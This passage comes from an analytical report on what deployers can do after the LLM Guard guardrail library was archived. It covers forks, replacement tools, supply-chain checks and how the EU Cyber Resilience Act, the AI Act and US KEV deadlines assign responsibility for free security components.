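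Other people have republished the classifier under new names. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a compressed copy, half the size of the original, and HikmaAI writes in the description that "no retraining was performed". For *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, astoreyai trained the classifier further, but on only 546 examples. Each has a 2026 date or a new version number, so a buyer could mistake either for a current detector.

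Some companies may therefore stop using LLM Guard but keep its classifier. Cankurt suggests NeMo Guardrails as a replacement, and Red Hat (2026) published a guide in September to running NeMo Guardrails with a "DeBERTa prompt injection configuration". Protect AI built its classifier on DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, but others have built on it too, so the name alone doesn't identify the classifier. Vulnerability scanners usually check packages and not model files, so a deployer has to ask the supplier which model a product uses and when it was last trained.

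It is unclear how many deployers have switched away from LLM Guard. In the 30 days before the June 2026 count, it had 266,751 downloads, about three times its monthly average since 2023. Automated builds account for some of these. Over the previous three months, 39% of downloads were of versions older than 0.3.16, the last update, so a year after its release many users still had not installed it. Public figures for the months since the project was archived are lacking, as are accounts from companies that switched.

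### The choices left

A deployer can move to another library, buy a service, or use a fork, which is a copy of the code that someone else develops separately.

| Choice | Who repairs the code | Who updates the detection |
|---|---|---|
| Another library | Its maintainer | Its maintainer, or whoever publishes the model |
| Private fork | The deployer | The deployer |
| Community fork | Volunteers, perhaps only one | Possibly nobody |
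| Paid service | The vendor | The vendor |

Ben's advice to start by listing the scanners in use is sensible whichever option a company prefers. LLM Guard has 35 scanners, and he believes most teams run about four, which cover personal data, secrets, prompt injection and sometimes toxic language. He offers no data for this, but a company can check its own configuration in minutes. Presidio can replace the personal data scanner but not the others.

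When replacing LLM Guard, a deployer has to set classifier thresholds again using its own traffic, because a threshold chosen for one classifier does not carry over to another. If the old system put masked names back into replies, the new one needs to do the same. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a common interface from Mozilla.ai for different guardrail models, which would make the next replacement easier but add another dependency to maintain.

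Ben prefers moving the checks to a gateway, because a library protects only the parts of an application where developers remembered to call it. That is a real advantage to weigh against the damage a gateway break-in can do. His speed comparison is less fair, because it compares a gateway's pattern matching, which takes under 10 milliseconds, with LLM Guard's model-based scanners, which take 100 milliseconds to 5 seconds. A gateway would also be slower if it ran a similar model.

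The vendor of a paid service has a commercial reason to keep its detection current. But a hosted service such as Lakera Guard receives every prompt it checks, and LLM Guard's users may have chosen a local library to avoid that. Vendors can also be acquired or close. Ben notes that Helicone, another tool for applications built on language models, went into maintenance mode after an acquisition, and that Humanloop closed after its team joined Anthropic. Customers of a closed service have to act at once because it stops working, while LLM Guard's users can put off replacing the library for years.

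A private fork can keep the code safe if the company has engineers to maintain it. Keeping the detection current is much harder, because a single company would struggle to match the more than 300,000 prompts Protect AI had collected and what it heard from users every day. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since the further training on 546 examples took 56 seconds on an ordinary processor. For most deployers, a private fork makes sense only as a way to stay safe while they move to something else.

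### What to check before trusting a fork

The community fork llm-guardrails-maintained had reached version 0.3.18 by June 2026. It supports Python 3.13 and 3.14, fixes several bugs and lets deployers adjust a scanner's sensitivity while it runs. Its list of improvements doesn't include retraining any of Protect AI's models, so the fork mainly addresses the ageing code.

The fork's name needs checking first, because PyPI also has an unrelated package by other authors called "llm-guardrails". Someone who shortened the fork's name when typing it would install that package instead. Its 2025 release lists a placeholder, "your.email@example.com", as the author's address.

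The fork's source code sits in one person's GitHub account, and that person uploaded version 0.3.18 without Trusted Publishers. One stolen password could be enough for a malicious release, and the fork could stop as suddenly as the original if its maintainer lost interest. This arrangement doesn't suggest bad intent, and plenty of good software has a single maintainer.

A deployer should then compare the fork's code with version 0.3.16, using the PyPI package and not just the public repository, because the malicious LiteLLM releases in March existed only on PyPI. The comparison is manageable, since the fork's source package is 83 kilobytes and the original's is 70. The reviewer should look especially for new network connections and code that runs during installation, and check which models the fork downloads and from whom. Testing one or two of the claimed fixes would show whether the maintainer's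 list is reliable.

Copies published by companies need these checks too. The security company Akto published its own copy, version 0.3.17, in December 2025. The depscope.dev page *akto-llm-guard* lists about 125 downloads a week and no link to a source repository. With so few users, a serious fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Whether archiving was the right decision

Ben, who sells a competing product, still considers archiving "more honest than letting a repo rot silently". The project's history supports him. For almost 14 months after the last release, a new user would have seen a respected security company's name and a promise of constant improvement. The archive notice corrected the impression that the project was still maintained. Researchers can also see from it that they shouldn't wait for a reply, whereas Flair's maintainers left HiddenLayer's emails unanswered for weeks.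 The MIT licence lets anyone continue the work.

The case against ending support is that Protect AI encouraged people to rely on the library. It advertised the download figures when it bought Laiyer AI and credited users' feedback for improving the classifier. Those users now have to pay for a replacement or run a detector that attackers can study for as long as they like. They can fork the code, but that helps less than it would with an ordinary library, because a fork doesn't include Protect AI's staff, the user reports or the better models it kept for paying customers.

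Palo Alto Networks could reasonably decide to stop funding a free product that overlapped with its own, but its timing is harder to defend. It could have announced the decision in July 2025, provided security fixes for another year, and offered to hand the project to outside maintainers. This would have cost the company little, and support would have ended at about the same date. Deployers would have had that year to test replacements, and the people who later started separate forks might have worked on one together.

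## Who is responsible for a free guardrail library

Palo Alto Networks probably broke no law when it ended support for LLM Guard. The library's licence gave its users no guarantees, and the EU's new law on software security mostly exempts free software that earns its publisher no money. The law puts much more responsibility on companies that build free software into the products they sell.

### Manufacturers, stewards and volunteers

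The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the publisher is based. A publisher's duties depend on its role:

- A manufacturer develops a product, or has somebody develop it, and markets it under its own name. It can be a manufacturer even if it charges nothing, as long as it supplies the product as part of a commercial activity.
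- An open-source software steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. It can be a foundation or an ordinary company.
- A volunteer who publishes free software without making money from it has no duties under the CRA. Neither does someone who only contributes code to another person's project.

Free software counts as commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other services. It also counts if users have to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Regular releases and outside funding don't make a project commercial by themselves.

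Most open-source projects have no steward, because a steward must be a legal entity and few projects have a company or foundation behind them. The ORC Working Group, an Eclipse Foundation group that helps open-source projects deal with the law, takes this view, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The one-person fork of LLM Guard probably has no steward. Hosting a package doesn't by itself make PyPI responsible for it.

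### What applies now and what starts in December 2027

Manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

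Nearly everything else that matters for guardrails starts on 11 December 2027.

| Duty | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 | Probably from 11 December 2027, in a narrower form |
| Check third-party components and report their flaws to the maintainer | From 11 December 2027 | None |
| Repair vulnerabilities during a support period | From 11 December 2027, usually for at least five years | None, but it needs a written security policy |
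| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The reporting duty does not seem to apply to stewards yet. The article on reporting is already in effect, but the article that extends it to stewards takes effect only when the rest of the law does. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* fits this reading, since it describes the reporting website as open to manufacturers and, "once applicable", to stewards.

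The article on fines also applies only from December 2027, so it is unclear what penalty a manufacturer faces for a missed report before then. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The exemptions as originally published seem to contain a drafting error, because they don't mention the paragraph that sets the fine for late reports. The European Commission nevertheless says that stewards face no fines.

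The EU's legal database marks the CRA as changed, but it dates the current version to 20 November 2024, the day the act was first published. That suggests a correction rather than new duties. In September 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, still gave the original start dates.

LiteLLM's malicious release of 21 October 2026 came less than six weeks after the reporting requirement took effect. An incident counts as severe if it puts malicious code into a product or onto its users' systems, which this one did. If BerriAI supplied that release in the EU as part of a commercial product, it had 24 hours from discovering the problem to send a warning. It is unclear whether BerriAI sent one or considers itself a manufacturer.

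### A company that gives away a library and sells a service

BerriAI publishes LiteLLM for free and sells an enterprise version. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance of July 2026 treats free and paid versions as separate products, even if their code is almost identical. On that reading, BerriAI is the manufacturer of the paid version and the steward of the free one. Selling optional support separately doesn't make the free version commercial.

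The boundary is less clear when the free software leads users to paid services. If a library works on its own and its publisher also sells a dashboard, the publisher is probably only a steward of the library. If the library did little except connect customers to the publisher's paid servers, it would look much more like a commercial product. Guardrails AI's library was somewhere in between, because it ran on the developer's machine but could use validator models on the company's servers. Whether the company was only a steward would depend on how it made money from those servers.

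The legal text also differs between languages, as Fermigier (2026) shows in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org. The English version defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that manufactures anything, while the French version excludes only the manufacturer of the software being supported. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. The guidance allows a company to be the manufacturer of one edition of a piece of software and the steward of another, but neither the English nor the French version does.

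The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Sources disagree about whether the guidance is final. Orrick describes it as adopted on 27 July, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* says it was approved in draft and is awaiting translation. It is unclear whether a company like BerriAI would have a manufacturer's duties for its free edition, or no duties at all, if the court rejected the Commission's reading.

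Under the Commission's reading, people who use the free edition get weaker protection. A manufacturer must inform affected users about an exploited vulnerability. A steward must report it to the authorities, but its duty to inform users covers only severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Users of free LiteLLM would therefore be entitled to a warning about a malicious release from a hijacked pipeline, but not about attacks on a flaw like the one in its database query.

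LiteLLM plans to release urgent fixes privately. Under the guidance, software counts as open source only if its code is publicly available, not just given to customers. A fix that only paying customers can get would presumably count as ordinary commercial software until LiteLLM published it.

### A large firm's free toolkit

Microsoft is probably the steward of Presidio, and NVIDIA of NeMo Guardrails, as long as they don't make money from these free toolkits. The CRA's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, expressly include among stewards organisations that publish free software in a business context. A firm's size doesn't affect its role.

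From December 2027, such a firm will need a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities. It will have to cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws. It won't have to keep repairing the toolkit for five years, so it could archive the project, much as Palo Alto Networks archived LLM Guard.

If the firm also builds the toolkit into a paid product, it is the manufacturer of that product and has to handle vulnerabilities in all of it, including the toolkit. Users of the free version would probably benefit, since the firm would have little reason to keep the fixes to itself.

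OpenAI's Privacy Filter is harder to classify. The CRA defines free software by its openly shared source code, but a trained model consists mostly of numbers. The legal text is unclear on whether publishing those numbers counts as sharing source code.

### An archived project

LLM Guard's users have almost no claim under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). If Protect AI made no money from the free library, it was at most an "open-source software steward", and an owner that has stopped supporting a project no longer meets that definition.

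The library was arguably commercial, because Protect AI used it to promote a paid version. Even so, the repair duties don't apply to a product already on the market before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date, so only the reporting duty would remain. *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that this duty continues after support ends but doesn't require companies to search their old products for problems. Palo Alto Networks would have to report an exploited flaw only if it learned of one.

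The law will be stricter with newer commercial products. A manufacturer must set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless they will use it for less. The manufacturer must also tell buyers the month and year support ends. LLM Guard's repository was three years old when its owner archived it. A manufacturer that launched a paid library in 2028 and abandoned it after three years would normally break the rules.

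Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a company that sells a substantially changed version of an archived project becomes the manufacturer of at least the changed part, but a volunteer who offers a free fork does not. Companies that sell products containing Protect AI's old classifier will have to handle its vulnerabilities for as long as they support those products. It is uncertain whether outdated detection counts as a vulnerability, but the CRA defines the term as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which might be broad enough to include it.

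### A bank that builds in a free gateway

If a bank runs LiteLLM on its own servers behind a chatbot on its website, the CRA probably doesn't apply. As Orrick explains, software that people use remotely is generally a service and not a product.

The answer may change if the chatbot is part of a phone app that the bank's customers install. The CRA covers the app as a product, and also covers remote processing that the app needs if the bank developed that processing or is responsible for its development. BerriAI wrote the gateway, but the bank configured it and built it into its own system. The CRA probably covers that system, though the legal text is open to interpretation.

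If it is covered, the bank will have to check LiteLLM before building it in. The European Union suggests several ways to do this:

- checking whether the component carries the CE mark, which shows that its manufacturer declares it meets EU rules
- looking at its history of security updates
- searching public databases for known vulnerabilities
- running additional security tests

How thorough the bank must be depends on the risk. A gateway that holds every provider key needs more than a database search.

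A bank that finds a flaw will have to tell the maintainer, repair its own product and share any code it wrote for the repair. It doesn't have to persuade the maintainer to use that code, according to the guidance quoted by Huehn in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*, but it can't wait for a reply before repairing its product. HiddenLayer heard nothing from Flair's maintainers for weeks, and a bank in the same position would have to fix its own copy and reapply the fix with each update.

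The reporting duty already applies to a covered app. Fermigier argues that a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw in a component only if its product includes the faulty code and can run it. A bank that never switched on LiteLLM's connections to outside tools might therefore not have to report a flaw in them.

Banks must also manage their technology risks under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Orrick notes that the Commission may explain in later guidance how the two laws interact. Until then, a bank would be unwise to assume that being outside the CRA lets it use an unmaintained gateway.

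### The AI Act and free components

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but normally not chatbots that answer questions about payments.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to protect it against attackers who try to change its behaviour, including with inputs designed to make a model err. An evaded classifier could therefore matter under the Act whether or not the evasion deserves a CVE. Under the CRA, a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the CRA's security requirements and its manufacturer demonstrates this in the required declaration. The system must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

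The AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of tools and components, specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their components under a free licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that uses Presidio in a credit-scoring system therefore can't demand such an agreement from Microsoft, but the bank's own duties stay the same.

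None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The bank's credit-scoring duties would begin nine days before most of the CRA applies.

### Whom KEV deadlines bind

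CISA's deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities in its KEV catalogue bind US federal civilian agencies but not private companies or state governments, and they don't cover national security systems. The deadline for LiteLLM's database flaw therefore put no legal duty on BerriAI or its private customers.

A contractor that runs a system for an agency is affected indirectly, because the agency remains responsible for the system's security. Private companies can also write KEV deadlines into their contracts. After a break-in, a customer might cite an ignored KEV listing as evidence of carelessness, although missing the deadline wouldn't in itself break the law.

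The American deadlines require certain users to repair their systems, while the European ones require manufacturers to report attacks. CISA counts failed attempts as evidence of exploitation, but the CRA requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A vulnerability can therefore enter the KEV catalogue without triggering a report in Europe.

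### What open-source licences disclaim

LLM Guard uses the MIT licence, which offers no warranty and excludes the authors' liability for damage. The Apache 2.0 licence, used by Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, has similar terms and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is suitable. It lets anyone sell support or a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A company that downloads a free guardrail has no contractual right to repairs unless it buys support that includes them.

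These disclaimers have limits. Apache 2.0 excludes liability except where the law requires it, for instance for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A licence is also an arrangement between the publisher and the user, so it can't cancel duties that a regulator enforces.

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the CRA's recitals, it makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products regardless of fault, and a lack of security updates can make a product unsafe. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so a company whose provider keys were stolen couldn't use the directive. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

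### The case for making deployers responsible

Deployers have the most control over how much harm a flaw can do. BerriAI doesn't know whether a particular gateway can reach a payment system, but a bank that runs the gateway does, and can disconnect the two. The bank also accepted a licence with no warranty and avoided paying for a commercial product. The CRA is broadly consistent with this reasoning, since it requires manufacturers to check and repair the free components they use, even when the components' authors have no duties.

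When each deployer has to review the library itself, they all repeat the same work. If 1,000 companies each took 20 hours a year to review one library, the total would be 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 full-time engineers. A single thorough audit could replace much of that. Many deployers also lack the skills to review a gateway, and hardly any could keep a prompt-injection classifier up to date.

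Simple checks also have limited value. In March 2026, LiteLLM would have passed a review of its update history, and no vulnerability database listed its malicious versions when they appeared.

Lack of awareness is another obstacle. In June, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned that 66% of people working with open source were unaware of the CRA and unready for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

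However, a deployer can be responsible without doing all the work. It can buy support, choose another tool or limit what the component can reach. Only the deployer can make these decisions. The argument is a much weaker reason to leave repairs to deployers.

### The case for making companies that profit pay

Companies that publish free software often benefit from it, as Protect AI did from LLM Guard. It seems fair to expect something in return from a company that encourages people to rely on its software. Companies that use the software commercially also benefit, and would have to pay for a replacement if it disappeared.

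Under the CRA, a project doesn't become commercial merely by accepting money from manufacturers, so that concern is no excuse for not contributing. A panel organised by the Eclipse Foundation reached a similar conclusion about sponsorships and occasional donations.

CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language, raised other possibilities in its comments on the draft guidance. A steward might sell voluntary attestations, which are documented checks that a project meets security requirements, and use the money to support maintainers. Maintainers could also own the steward as a cooperative.

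The main objection to putting more duties on publishers is that they may stop publishing. If Protect AI had faced a five-year repair duty for LLM Guard, it might have kept the code private, and nobody could have forked it. Paying users could share the cost, but each of them has a reason to let the others pay. Companies that must share their repairs under the CRA will at least contribute code, though a maintainer still needs time to review it. Fermigier lists who pays maintainers among the questions the law leaves open.

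Money doesn't guarantee good security either. Companies with paid staff publish both LiteLLM and Trivy, and attackers still compromised both.

A smaller duty would be easier to justify. Lawmakers could require stewards that are companies to give notice before they end support, much as manufacturers will have to tell buyers when support ends. This would cost the stewards little and leave them free to end support.

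### The case for public funding

Thousands of organisations can depend on the same free component without any of them having enough reason to pay for its upkeep. Public bodies already support shared security work, such as the CVE programme and the KEV catalogue, and government departments also use open-source software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays to maintain widely used open-source software.

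The CRA provides for a similar approach to security checks by allowing the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes for free software. Users, manufacturers or public administrations could pay for the assessments, and one good assessment could save many deployers from repeating the same review. No such programme existed in September 2026, according to Fermigier. An attestation would also have to identify the version it covered, since a malicious release can follow a safe one the next day.

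Public funding has its own weaknesses. A grant to LiteLLM would partly subsidise a company that already sells an enterprise version. Officials may choose tools that are outdated by the time the money arrives, especially if they fund prompt-injection classifiers. Public support can also shrink, as it did when NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE in full.

Public money is easiest to justify for things that many tools share, such as package registries and independent audits. Another good use would be a regularly updated collection of attacks and harmless messages that deployers could use to test any classifier.
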